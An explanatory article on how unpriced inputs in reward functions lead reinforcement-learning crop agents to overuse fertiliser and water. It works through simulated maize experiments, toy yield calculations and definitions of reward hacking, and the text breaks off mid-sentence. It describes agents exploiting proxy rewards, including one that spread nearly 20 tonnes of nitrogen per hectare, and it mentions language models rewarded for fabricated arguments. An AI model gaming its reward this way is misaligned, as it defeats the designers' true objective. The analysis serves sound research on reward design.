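# Unpriced inputs in reinforcement learning: how reward functions lead agents to overuse fertiliser, water, energy and computation

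## Reward functions, prices and what happens when an input costs nothing

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, trained a program to manage a simulated maize field in Florida with nitrogen fertiliser priced at zero. The program applied 19,920 kg of nitrogen to one hectare in a season, about a hundred times the dose that gave nearly the same harvest when nitrogen cost money.

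In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward. If the reward does not fall when the agent applies fertiliser, nothing in the training teaches it to apply less.

### States, actions and rewards on a farm

The state is what the agent can observe on a given day: the weather, soil moisture, how far the maize has grown and how much fertiliser the field has already had. The action is what the agent does that day. Tao and colleagues let their agent choose daily among five amounts of irrigation water and five amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 160 kg per hectare. The top amount is the action limit for nitrogen, the most that the environment allows in one step. A policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions. For example,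 part of a policy could be "add 40 kg when the plants have eight leaves and the soil is moist".

The number comes from the reward function. In the maize experiment it had this form:

reward = grain price × yield (on harvest day only) − nitrogen price × nitrogen applied − water price × water applied − a weight × nitrate washed out of the soil

The agent maximises the discounted return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

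return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The maize experiment used 0.99 per day, so a dollar of grain a hundred days from now counts for about 37 cents today.

Inputs are things the agent uses up to get a result, such as nitrogen and water. The price of an input is the amount the reward function subtracts for each unit used, which may differ from what a supplier charges. An input is unpriced when that amount is zero even though using the input costs someone something. Designers train the agent on a proxy reward, a formula that stands in for what they want, the true objective. If a farmer wants profit but trains an agent on revenue from grain, the proxy leaves out the costs.

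### The pricing rule

Suppose the agent fertilises the field once. Write g for the reward per kilogram of grain, p for the price per kilogram of nitrogen, and Y(N) for the yield at a dose of N kilograms. The reward is then gY(N) − pN. One more kilogram of nitrogen adds some extra grain, the marginal product Y′(N). It raises the reward by g × Y′(N) and lowers it by p. While the gain exceeds the price, adding nitrogen pays. If the marginal product shrinks as the dose grows, which is the usual case with fertiliser, the best dose is the one at which the two are equal:

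g × Y′(N) = p

Farm advisers teach the same rule. Sawyer, Nafziger and colleagues (2006), in *Concepts and Rationale for Regional Nitrogen Rate Guidelines for Corn*, define the economic optimum as the point where the extra grain from the last increment of nitrogen is worth just what that nitrogen costs, so the best dose falls as nitrogen gets more expensive. With maize at $4 a bushel, Purdue Extension's *Adjust Nitrogen Rate to Maximize Profit in Corn* recommends 171 pounds an acre in central Indiana when nitrogen costs $0.90 a pound and 124 when it costs $1.60. After conflict stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz and urea rose 41% in a month, MSU Extension's *Evaluating nitrogen rates for corn with high fertilizer prices* (2026) pointed Michigan growers to lower rates by the same reasoning.

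The rule also applies when nitrogen is cheap. AgriNews' *maximum return calculator determines best nitrogen rates* (2022) quotes a recollection that when nitrogen cost 5 cents a pound, "we just used plenty." That amount was still limited. Even if fertiliser were free, a farmer would have to haul and spread it, and those costs rise with the amount used. If an agent's reward function gives nitrogen a weight of zero, no such cost limits how much the agent applies.

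### A toy field

The following field is an illustration. Its yield in kilograms per hectare is

Y(N) = 4000 + 60N − 0.15N² for doses up to 200 kg, and 10,000 for any larger dose.

Grain earns $0.158 per kilogram and nitrogen costs $0.79 per kilogram, the prices Tao and colleagues used to calculate real profit. The yield curve is made up, but it has a standard shape in agronomy, a quadratic rise followed by a plateau. Cerrato and Blackmer, cited in *Economically Optimal Rate for Nutrient Application to Maize*, compared curve shapes and found that this one best described how maize responds to nitrogen.

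The marginal product is 60 − 0.3N. Setting its value equal to the price of nitrogen gives 0.158 × (60 − 0.3N) = 0.79, so the last kilogram of nitrogen must add 5 kg of grain, and the best dose is about 183 kg. If the reward function doubles the price, the last kilogram must add 10 kg of grain, and the best dose drops to about 167 kg. At a price of zero, the agent adds nitrogen until the marginal product reaches zero at 200 kg, and every larger dose scores the same.

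| Nitrogen price in the reward | Dose (kg/ha) | Grain (kg/ha) | Profit at true prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.58 | 167 | 9,833 | $1,422 |
| $0.79 | 183 | 9,958 | $1,429 |
| $0, agent stops at 200 | 200 | 10,000 | $1,422 |
| $0, agent goes on to 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | −$14,220 |

Real fields behave much like the toy field near the optimum. *Environmental and societal costs of maize production decrease by addressing the uncertainty* (Palmero, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same type of curve to trials across the US Corn Belt. In the 32 trials it kept, the dose for maximum yield averaged 198 kg per hectare and the dose for maximum profit averaged 180, at a mean price ratio of 5.34 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen. Dropping from the higher dose to the lower one reduced the yield by 11 to 68 kg of grain, compared with 42 kg in the toy field.

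Charging the agent double for nitrogen and charging it nothing both lose the farm about $7 a hectare, as long as the agent with free nitrogen happens to stop at 200. So the large loss in the last row of the table has little to do with the agent trying to grow extra grain.

The toy field leaves out discounting. If the agent paid for nitrogen at sowing and sold the grain a hundred days later, a discount factor of 0.99 a day would lower the best dose at the true price from 183 kg to about 154 kg. Discounting acts like a higher price on anything the agent buys early, but it leaves a price of zero unchanged, so it would not reduce the dose if nitrogen were free.

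### Three situations that look alike

A zero price opens the way to overuse in more than one manner, and the remedies differ.

When nitrogen is free, the agent's reward is its grain revenue, which rises from $1,573 to $1,580 as the dose increases from 183 to 200 kg. Training therefore pushes the dose towards 200 kg, and a better learning algorithm will reach that dose more reliably. The damage is small because the marginal product of nitrogen is already close to zero in this range. Removing the excess requires a roughly correct nitrogen price, since at half the true price the best dose would still be about 192 kg.

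Above 200 kg the reward does not change. Doses of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 kg all earn $1,580, so training does not favour any of them. The dose the agent settles on depends on the action limit and on chance, such as the random starting weights of its neural network or the actions it happened to try early on.

An indifferent agent tends towards the typical available action, which here is a heavy dose. If it picked at random each day among 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 kg, it would average 80 kg a day and would typically be past 200 kg by the third day, with most of the season still to come. Increasing the total from 200 to 20,000 kg loses the toy farm $15,642, more than two thousand times what it loses between 183 and 200 kg.

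In theory, though, this is the easiest overuse to stop, because any positive price breaks the tie. At one cent per kilogram, the best dose is 199.8 kg. In practice, the price can be far from accurate, but it must be large enough to affect the agent's choice despite errors in its estimates of what each action is worth. One cent may be too little.

**Steady gain.** Suppose the field is slightly different, and each kilogram of nitrogen above 200 kg adds 0.01 kg of grain, without limit. Going from 200 to 20,000 kg then produces 198 kg more grain, worth about $31, and uses $15,642 of fertiliser. If nitrogen is free in the reward function, the best policy is to apply the maximum dose the action limit allows on every day of the season, and the overuse no longer depends on chance. The threshold price here is only about a sixth of a cent per kilogram. The agent stays at the limit if the price is below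 that, and the dose falls back to about 200 kg if it is above. The threshold is higher where extra input earns more.

Maize yield does sometimes rise in a straight line with added nitrogen. Palmero and colleagues found this at about 12% of their sites. Their trials stopped at 315 kg per hectare, however, so they didn't test whether yield keeps rising at thousands of kilograms.

An agent that spreads 20,000 kg may do so because larger doses keep raising its reward or because the dose makes no difference to its reward, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. Comparing the reward at a high dose and a low one can distinguish the two cases. So can repeating the training from different random starts, because agents should end up at many different doses if the dose doesn't affect reward, but cluster near the limit if larger doses raise it.

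### Reward hacking, side effects and externalities

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true objective, whether or not the agent intends it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software-writing agents, describes it as exploiting an omission in the specification or in the model of the environment, and says that it requires no deception. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but says that the boundary is fuzzy. The maize field could fall on either side, because one can blame the missing price on nitrogen or the missing cap on the season's total, and adding either would fix the problem.

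Formal definitions differ in how they treat the region of indifference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy strictly raises the proxy reward while strictly lowering the true one. On the toy field, moving from 183 to 20,000 kg meets this definition because the proxy reward rises by $7 while the farm loses more than $15,000. Moving from 200 to 20,000 kg does not, because the proxy reward stays the same. The same gap appears in one of their examples, in which a household robot should clean three rooms that its owner values equally, but its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. That reward is unhackable by their definition, since no gain on the proxy comes with a loss on the true reward, even though it gives the robot no reason to clean the third room, the kitchen.

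*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to ordinary behaviour, called the base policy. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a farmer's doses vary between 100 and 150 kg. Revenue and profit rise together in that range, so revenue is a fair proxy for profit. An agent that settles at 200 kg earns more profit than the farmer, so it has not hacked the reward. An agent that settles at 20,000 kg earns less profit than the farmer, so it has, even if revenue is the same at both doses. This test is more useful for unpriced inputs because the heaviest waste can occur where the proxy reward is flat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar flat regions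 in the scoring of language models, where a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same mark.

A negative side effect is harm that an agent does to parts of its surroundings that its objective leaves out. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They argue that an objective about one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Heavy use of an unpriced input is a side effect of this sort when it depletes a supply or pollutes something else. With nitrogen overuse, unlike the broken vase, the designer has the advantage of knowing in advance which quantity to watch.

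Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people outside the decision that caused it. The usual remedy is a tax equal to the damage done by one more unit, and pricing an input in a reward function works the same way. But a cost missing from an agent's reward is not always an externality. A real farmer pays the fertiliser bill, so it is not an externality, even though the agent's reward left it out. Nitrate in the groundwater is an externality because its cost falls on whoever drinks the water. In a five-year Minnesota study that Sawyer and colleagues describe, raising the dose from 150 to 225 pounds an acre cut the farmer's return by $27 an acre and increased nitrate in the water below the roots from 17 to 32 mg per litre.

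A reward function can therefore include every market price and still omit the cost of pollution. Palmero and colleagues put the social cost of leached nitrogen at $18.54 per kilogram, and they cite two studies in which the best dose for society is 28 and 70 kg per hectare below the most profitable one. On the toy field, an agent would cut its dose by 28 kg per hectare if nitrogen were priced at about $2.12 per kilogram, and by 70 kg per hectare at about $4.11, compared with the market price of $0.79. A shadow price is a price at which an agent keeps within a chosen cap without being forced to.

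A zero price is a design error only if using the input costs someone money or causes harm. Maize uses sunlight, for example, and no one would add a charge for it. Amodei and colleagues write that if everyone likes a side effect, "there's no need to avoid it". The same applies to an input whose use costs nothing and harms no one, so the agent can use as much of it as the action limit allows. Tao and colleagues deliberately set the nitrogen price to zero to see what the agent would do if nitrogen were free. If nitrogen cost nothing to make, spread or clean up, 19,920 kg would be as good an answer as 200 kg.

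## Simulated maize grown with free nitrogen and free water

The agent that spread 19,920 kg of nitrogen was one of five that Tao and colleagues trained on a simulated field in Florida. The prices differed for each agent, but the field, weather and learning method were the same. Tao and colleagues then trained five more on a field in Zaragoza, Spain. Some agents had free water and others had free nitrogen, and the two kinds of overuse were quite different.

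### The simulator and the agent

The maize grew in DSSAT, the Decision Support System for Agrotechnology Transfer, a crop model that agronomists have developed over about thirty years. It calculates day by day how water and nitrogen move through the soil and how much the plants take up. Normally a user enters the whole season's fertiliser and irrigation plan before the simulation starts, so an agent cannot react to the field as the crop grows. *gym-DSSAT* (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, 2022) changed the program so that it pauses after every simulated day, outputs the state of the field and accepts an action. The standard field copies a 1982 maize experiment on the University of Florida's farm in Gainesville. A season lasts about 156 days, and a laptop computes one day in under three milliseconds, so an agent can practise on thousands of seasons.

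Gym-DSSAT penalises fertiliser use by default. Each day's reward is the nitrogen the plants take up, minus half a point for every kilogram applied. Gautron and colleagues preferred a fixed penalty to a market price because fertiliser costs change over time. Their agent, trained with this reward, applied 83 kg per hectare in an average season, compared with 116 kg in the original experiment, and harvested 6% less grain. Tao and colleagues therefore chose the price of zero themselves when they replaced this reward with one based on grain revenue and costs.

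The agent was a deep Q-network that chose each day from 25 combinations of nitrogen and water, with water limited to 24 litres per square metre (equivalent to 24 mm of rain). For each combination, a neural network estimates the discounted total of rewards if the agent chooses it today and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent picks the combination with the highest estimate. Training repeatedly moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action on the following day.

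The agent first chooses at random, and the share of random choices then falls to zero. Tao (2022) reports in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning, Imitation Learning, and Crop Simulations*, a master's thesis on the Florida experiments, that training lasted 4,000 seasons and that the random phase involved heavy fertilising and irrigation. Over 156 days, random choices average about 12,500 kg of nitrogen per hectare and 1,900 litres of water per square metre. At full prices those inputs cost nearly $12,000 a hectare, so the agent has a strong reason to cut back. If nitrogen is free, the agent starts from the same heavy doses but has no cost-related reason to reduce the nitrogen.

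### Five sets of prices

Tao and colleagues trained one agent at each site on each of these sets of weights for the reward function (leached nitrate is what water washes out of the soil):

| Reward function | Grain (per kg) | Nitrogen (per kg) | Water (per L/m²) | Leached nitrate (per kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prices | 0.158 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Free water | 0.158 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Free nitrogen | 0.158 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
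| Double nitrogen price | 0.158 | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Leaching charge | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The first four are in dollars per hectare. For comparison, Tao and colleagues also simulated ordinary practice, which in Florida meant a production guide for maize farmers. These are the Florida results, with profit calculated at full prices in every row:

| Florida, 1982 | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached (kg/ha) | Grain (kg/ha) | Profit |
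|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | $984 |
| Full prices | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | $1,425 |
| Free water | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | $813 |
| Free nitrogen | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | −$14,139 |
| Double nitrogen price | 160 | 102 | 35 | 10,358 | $1,398 |
| Leaching charge | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | $1,417 |

For Zaragoza, the comparison was a survey of what local maize farmers do:

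| Zaragoza, 1995 | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Water (L/m²) | Leached (kg/ha) | Grain (kg/ha) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed practice | 250 | 752 | 4 | 10,990 | $712 |
| Full prices | 240 | 330 | 0 | 10,477 | $1,103 |
| Free water | 200 | 1,068 | 6 | 10,923 | $393 |
| Free nitrogen | 10,640 | 324 | 0 | 10,626 | −$7,083 |
| Double nitrogen price | 120 | 336 | 0 | 9,601 | $1,053 |
| Leaching charge | 200 | 390 | 0 | 10,589 | $1,086 |

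With full prices, the agents improved on ordinary practice almost entirely by using less water and nitrogen. The Florida agent made about $440 a hectare more than following the production guide would have, and all but $13 of that came from these savings. The Zaragoza agent gave up 513 kg of grain because the water it saved was worth far more than the grain.

### Free water

When water was free, the Florida agent used 732 litres per square metre instead of 120 and harvested 392 kg more grain, which raised its reward by about $62. The extra water would have cost $673 at the true price, so the farm's profit dropped to $813, less than it would have made by following the production guide. In Zaragoza, the agent's reward rose by $102, but the extra water would have cost $812, and profit ended up $319 below that of the surveyed farmers.

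The reward encouraged this overuse. Each extra litre per square metre in Florida added about 0.64 kg of grain on average, worth ten cents, and cost the agent nothing. A water price of a little over ten cents, less than a tenth of the true price, would have been enough to make the full-price policy score higher than the free-water policy, though an agent trained at that price might still have learned a policy between the two.

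The Florida agent still limited its irrigation when water was free. Its total equals about 30 days at the action limit, in a season five times as long. One likely reason is that heavy watering washes nitrate out of the soil (leaching rose from 36 to 59 kg), so overwatering would have wasted nitrogen that the agent still had to pay for.

### Free nitrogen

With a limit of 160 kg a day, the Florida agent must have fertilised on at least 125 days of the season to apply 19,920 kg. The full-price agent could have applied its 200 kg in two days.

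All this fertiliser hardly changed the reward. If nitrogen is free, the heavy policy scores 1,598 and the full-price policy scores 1,583, a difference of $15. Only $2 of that came from 13 kg of extra grain. The other $13 came from using slightly less water, which may have had nothing to do with the nitrogen. Tao and colleagues print 1,538 for the full-price policy, and the 2024 papers discussed below repeat it, but the weights give 1,583. Two digits seem to be transposed, which makes the gain look four times as large as it was.

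The agent gained at most $15 of reward by adding 19,720 kg of nitrogen. A price of less than a tenth of a cent per kilogram would have been enough to rank the full-price policy first. In Zaragoza, the agent gained $30 from an extra 10,400 kg, and a price of a third of a cent per kilogram would have been enough. Almost all of this excess seems to have made no difference to the reward, as in the flat part of the toy field.

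A Q-network has no good way to choose a dose in that situation. Once the crop has enough nitrogen, the five possible doses are worth practically the same, so the network picks whichever one it happens to overestimate. Its inputs are also similar on neighbouring days, so a dose with a slightly higher estimated value one day will probably have a higher one the next day too. The errors therefore add up over the season instead of cancelling out.

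A reward of 1,598 looks like an ordinary good season, so a designer would have to look at the fertiliser total to notice the problem.

### Would so much nitrogen harm the crop?

Applying 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare means putting about 2 kg on every square metre, the amount in more than 4 kg of urea. Fertiliser injures roots and seedlings through salt and ammonia at much lower concentrations, so a real field treated like this would very probably have no harvest. But the simulated field produced slightly more grain than the one that received 200 kg.

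Gautron and colleagues say that too little nitrogen is a problem for the crop and that a surplus pollutes water. They also say that bad management can cause crop failure and end a simulated season early, but applying 19,920 kg did not cause crop failure here. The simulator evidently tracks where some of the surplus goes, since 6,205 kg leached away, but the yields show no sign of harm to the plants.

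The overdose is therefore so large because the reward omits the price of fertiliser and the simulator apparently omits the damage from applying too much. If yield fell once the soil became toxic, the agent would lose grain revenue, which would give it a reason to stop even with free fertiliser. It would probably still apply too much, because the damage would begin well above the most profitable dose. A figure like 19,920 kg reflects the simulator as much as the agent, and is not a forecast for a real farm.

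### Language models as farm managers

Two later papers partly test whether a better learner would return to a sensible dose on its own. *The New Agronomists* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) kept the same fields, actions and prices but replaced the small network, which had about 0.2 million parameters, with DistilBERT, a compact language model with about 60 million. The model received each day's measurements as sentences. *CROPS* (Wu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) also used DistilBERT, but hid a random part of the measurements during training so that the agent would cope better with missing data.

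With full prices, both language models made more profit than the small network. In Florida, profit was $1,425 with the small network, $1,464 with one language model and $1,578 with the other, CROPS. In Zaragoza, the figures were $1,103, $1,192 and $1,347. When nitrogen was free, both language models still applied about 10,000 kg. The table below compares each agent's free-nitrogen policy with its full-price policy. The last column shows the difference in reward between the two policies when nitrogen is free.

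| Agent and site | Nitrogen at full prices (kg/ha) | Nitrogen when free (kg/ha) | Change in grain (kg/ha) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, Florida | 200 | 19,920 | +13 | +$15 |
| Language model, Florida | 160 | 10,000 | +1,750 | +$197 |
| CROPS, Florida | 200 | 10,120 | +1,508 | +$284 |
| Small network, Zaragoza | 240 | 10,640 | +149 | +$30 |
| Language model, Zaragoza | 160 | 10,000 | +97 | +$29 |
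| CROPS, Zaragoza | 200 | 10,000 | 0 | −$141 |

Two of the printed figures need correcting. *The New Agronomists* gives the language model's full-price dose in Florida as 122 kg, but its profit figures are consistent only with 160 kg. *CROPS* gives its Florida free-nitrogen policy a score of −1,300 when nitrogen costs double, but calculating the score from the weights gives about −14,000.

Zaragoza is the clearest case of indifference. CROPS harvested 10,989 kg of grain there with either 200 kg or 10,000 kg of nitrogen. Its free-nitrogen agent also used 128 litres per square metre more water than its full-price agent for no extra grain, so it scored worse than the full-price agent even on the free-nitrogen reward. Similarly, the CROPS agent trained with free water there scored 1,546 on the free-water reward, while the full-price agent would have scored 1,578.

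The Florida results are harder to interpret. Both language models harvested at least 1,500 kg more grain with free nitrogen, so their overuse may have earned them more reward. It would have taken a price of two or three cents per kilogram to deter this, which is under 4% of the true price but about 25 to 40 times the price needed to deter the small network. But the nitrogen may not have produced the extra grain. CROPS harvested 13,417 kg with only 160 kg of nitrogen when water was free, while the small network harvested 10,865 kg with nearly 20 tonnes. The timing of water and fertiliser probably matters a great deal, and single runs can't separate its effect from that of the amount.

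The language models' reward gave them no reason to hold back, so the fact that they applied half as much as the small network should not be read as restraint. All four of their totals lie between 10,000 and 10,120 kg, and three are exactly 10,000 kg. A cut-off in the software that ignores further doses once the total reaches 10,000 kg would produce this pattern, though neither paper mentions one.

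Better learning raised the reward in Florida from 1,598 to 1,788 and then to 2,020, but the farm would still have lost about $6,000 a hectare. This is to be expected, because a stronger learner gets more out of the reward function it has, and that function leaves out the cost of fertiliser. It may even find ways to raise the reward with the free input that a weaker learner misses, and a higher price is then needed to deter overuse.

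### Doubling the nitrogen price and charging for leaching

Setting a price too high does far less damage than leaving it out, so a designer who doesn't know the price of an input should guess. When Tao and colleagues doubled the price of nitrogen, the Florida agent cut its dose from 200 to 160 kg, the smallest cut possible in 40-kg steps, and lost $27 of profit at the true price. The Zaragoza agent halved its dose to 120 kg and lost $50. Leaving nitrogen free cost the two farms $15,564 and $8,186.

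The fifth reward function added a charge of 5 for each kilogram of leached nitrate, which made little difference. In Florida, the full-price agent had already cut leaching from 213 kg under the production guide to 36 kg because it had to pay for nitrogen and water. The agent trained with the leaching charge leached slightly more, 39 kg, and scored 1,651 on its own reward function, on which the full-price agent would have scored 1,673. The weights may partly explain this, since they made water about 28% cheaper relative to grain than before, and the agents at both sites irrigated more.

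A leaching charge could matter much more if nitrogen were free. Tao and colleagues did not test that combination, but their figures suggest that charging for one kind of harm would limit overuse only where overuse causes that harm. In Florida, the charge for the 6,205 kg of leached nitrate would have been about 31,000, which would have given the agent a strong reason to use less nitrogen. In Zaragoza, the simulated field leached nothing even with 10,640 kg of nitrogen on it, so the charge would have been zero and the agent would have had no more reason to cut back than before.

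### Agents that applied nothing

Tao and colleagues also found that agents could learn to apply too little. The agents described so far could observe things that no farmer can easily measure, such as how much nitrogen the plants took up that day or how much had leached. When the researchers limited the agent to 12 of the 28 listed variables, ones that farmers can obtain, such as rainfall, soil moisture and growth stage, every policy ended up applying no nitrogen or water all season. Changing the network size, learning rate and batch size did not help.

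The prices were correct this time. Tao and colleagues say only that the problem is much harder with less information, but the agent may have given up because of how the reward is structured. Fertiliser lowers the reward on the day the agent applies it, while the reward for the grain comes months later and is heavily discounted. An agent that can't see whether the plants are short of nitrogen will struggle to work out which doses paid off, but the cost of each dose is obvious. Doing nothing is also safe, since Gautron and colleagues' unfertilised, rain-fed maize yielded 1,141 kg on average, worth about $180 at Tao and colleagues' grain price, whereas early random fertilising loses thousands.

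Tao and colleagues used imitation learning, in which one network learns to copy another's actions, to get around the problem. They recorded what the fully informed agents did and trained a second network to reproduce it from the 12 variables. In Florida the copy made $1,408, compared with the original's $1,425, and in Zaragoza it made slightly more than the original. Because the copy is trained without the reward, its behaviour still reflects the prices used to train the original, and a good copy of the free-nitrogen agent would also apply nitrogen by the tonne.

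### A price scenario or a warning?

Tao and colleagues present free water and free nitrogen as extreme price scenarios to show that the same method adapts to different goals. They point out that the policy trained on a given reward function nearly always scores highest on it. They also report the free-nitrogen agents' huge losses, which they attribute to nitrogen inputs "not punished during training". Wu and colleagues give the same explanation in *The New Agronomists*.

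The experiment is also a warning, because leaving out the fertiliser price by mistake would produce the same policy as deliberately setting it to zero. This is compatible with reading the experiment as evidence of adaptability, since a method that adapts to any reward function will adapt to a wrong one. But the free-nitrogen result is weak evidence of adaptability. The free-water agent adapted by turning extra water into extra grain. A sensible response to free nitrogen would have been to use a little more of it, but the small network used a hundred times more for almost no gain in reward.

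All these results come from a simulator with one season's weather at each site, and Tao and colleagues say they wanted to test the approach, not put it straight to use. They also evaluated only one policy for each reward function and warn that it may not be the best one from training, so small differences mean little. The $15 gain from free nitrogen in Florida is less than the $22 by which the agent trained on the leaching charge fell short of the full-price agent, so the true gain could well be zero. The difference between 200 and 19,920 kg is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

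Tao and colleagues ran every experiment at least ten times, so the spread of nitrogen totals across the other free-nitrogen runs would help to determine how much of the overuse occurred because extra nitrogen made no difference to the agent's reward.

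## Later crop studies: prices, penalties, caps and efficiency targets

Almost any price on nitrogen would have stopped the agents that got it free from spreading tonnes of fertiliser. Other crop researchers charged for inputs from the start, and their agents mostly used ordinary amounts. The kind of charge still mattered, because each one left something else free, and the agents tended to use more of whatever was free.

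### A price per kilogram

Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021), in *CropGym*, built a simulated field of Dutch winter wheat where an agent decides once a week how much nitrogen to apply. Its weekly reward, in kilograms per hectare, is:

reward = growth in grain − growth in grain on an unfertilised field − β × nitrogen applied

Over a season, this adds up to the extra grain that fertiliser produced, minus β times the total dose. Subtracting the unfertilised yield evens out good and bad years. It doesn't change the best dose, because the agent's actions don't affect what an unfertilised field would have grown.

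The weight β is the price of nitrogen measured in grain. Under the pricing rule, the best dose on the toy field is 197 kg per hectare if β is 1, 193 kg if it is 2 and 167 kg if it is 10. Overweg and colleagues put a Dutch farmer's own cost at a β of about 1 but trained their agent with a β of 10 to reduce pollution. The agent scored higher than the standard practice of three 60-kg doses in three of four test years. In two of the four years it harvested somewhat less grain because it fertilised less.

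The follow-up by Kallenberg, Overweg and colleagues, *Nitrogen management with reinforcement learning and crop growth models* (2023), also used a β of 10 but put the farmer's price at about 2. Both price estimates are low compared with the 5 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen in Tao and colleagues' experiment. The Dutch figures may be prices for bagged fertiliser, which is only partly nitrogen. If so, a β of 10 is closer to the market price than it seems.

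Even a high price did not prevent all overuse. In two dry test years, 2006 and 2010, lack of water limited the wheat so much that the best dose was zero. The agent could not predict in spring that the rain would fail, so it fertilised anyway and ended with a negative total reward.

The reward also included no penalty for driving a spreader over the field. The agent typically fertilised seven times a season, compared with three times in standard practice.

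### What a farmer's price leaves out

A farmer's fertiliser bill excludes the cost of other harms besides nitrate in groundwater. Overweg and colleagues also list water with too little oxygen for marine life and emissions of nitrous oxide, a potent greenhouse gas.

Nitrogen surpluses are common on real farms. *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Dutch winter wheat in which more than half the fields had a nitrogen surplus above 80 kg per hectare. The surplus is the nitrogen that goes into a field minus the nitrogen that leaves in the grain, and a European expert panel treats 80 kg as the upper limit for a low environmental impact. A larger study put the surplus at roughly 78 kg. These farmers had paid for their fertiliser, and Dutch law limits how much they may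 apply, but the price of the fertiliser did not include the cost of pollution.

Raising β can make up for this if the designer knows how far to raise it. Palmero and colleagues cite two estimates of society's best dose, which on the toy field would require a β of about 13 and 26. Kallenberg and colleagues chose a β of 10 to emphasise environmental costs and did not calculate it from an estimate of the damage.

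A single price per kilogram is also the same for a well-timed dose and one applied just before a storm. The crop model in both CropGym studies treats a fixed share of every dose as lost, whatever the weather, and keeps the rest available to the crop all season, so an agent trained on it can't learn to wait for a storm to pass. Kallenberg and colleagues call this a flaw, but they also relied on it to calculate the best possible dose for comparison. They applied the whole season's nitrogen at the start so that they didn't have to consider timing. The agent could not do the same because it was limited to 40 kg a week.

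### A leaching charge and a penalty above a threshold

One alternative is to charge separately for the nitrogen that escapes. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, did this for maize in Iowa and Florida, and added a penalty for large totals:

reward = 0.1 × plant weight (at harvest) − 0.1 × nitrogen applied − 0.1 × nitrate leached − excess over a threshold (on days when the agent fertilises)

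Plant weight includes everything above ground, so a kilogram of stalk is rewarded as much as a kilogram of grain. In Iowa, the agent used 240 kg of nitrogen per hectare and produced as much plant weight as a standard single dose of 280 kg. In Florida, where the simulated field had no irrigation, it used 80 kg. Its plants weighed 35% more than those given the same amount in one standard dose, and 33 kg of nitrate leached instead of 65 kg.

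The leaching charge contributed little to the reduction in leaching. The agent outscored the standard 80-kg dose by 167 points, of which only 3 came from reduced leaching and the rest from heavier plants. Better timing got more nitrogen into the maize, which left less to wash away.

The threshold penalty is much stronger. Each day the agent fertilises, it loses a point for every kilogram by which the season's total exceeds the threshold. With ten 40-kg doses beyond the threshold, it would lose 40 + 80 + … + 400 = 2,200 points, more than the whole Iowa crop earned. An agent that starts by fertilising at random therefore has a very strong reason to cut back. The penalty also favours large doses, because it applies each time the agent fertilises. An agent that goes 480 kg over the threshold loses 3,120 points in doses of 40 kg but only 960 in doses of 160 kg.

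The formula as printed allows the excess to be negative, which would give an agent a bonus whenever it fertilised while below the threshold. The scores that Wu and colleagues report rule out this bonus, because they match the formula only if the penalty is zero below the threshold. The match also holds for the 280-kg comparison, so the threshold in Iowa must have been at least 280 kg and had no effect on the final policy.

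### Caps with a large penalty

*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) rewarded yield and subtracted a large penalty when inputs exceeded caps of 80 kg of fertiliser per hectare and 40 cm of water a season. The trained agents scored higher than a simple rule that applied nitrogen and water up to the same caps, so they had learned something about timing. But a reward of this kind does not penalise inputs below the cap, so an agent has no reason to use less than the full allowance unless extra input harms the crop.

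Solow and colleagues also tested a penalty on pollution itself. Their simulated potato field loses nutrients when fertiliser has built up on the surface and rain or irrigation then washes it off. The reward was the yield, with 10,000 subtracted whenever this happened. They trained agents that could observe both rainfall and surface nitrogen, only one of these, or neither. Agents that could observe both were better at avoiding runoff, but still averaged some days of runoff over 15 seasons.

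An agent facing a penalty of 10,000 for runoff will still risk it when the expected gain is large enough. If a dose adds 500 kg of yield, applying it raises the expected reward as long as the chance of runoff is below 5%, because the expected penalty is then less than 500. The agent also can't see tomorrow's rain, so it will sometimes misjudge the risk. A larger penalty would make it more cautious, but if the penalty were large enough, the best policy would be never to fertilise.

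Imitation learning did not reliably preserve a cap either. Solow and colleagues trained an agent to grow barley with at most 20 kg of fertiliser and 20 cm of water, and it never exceeded the limits in the test seasons. They then trained three other programs to copy it from 100 recorded seasons. The worst averaged 29 kg of nitrogen, compared with the original's 17 kg, and applied too much on four or five days a season. The best still broke the limits about once every three seasons.

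### A target for nitrogen use efficiency

Baja and colleagues rewarded their agent for keeping the field's nitrogen in balance. Nitrogen use efficiency is a ratio:

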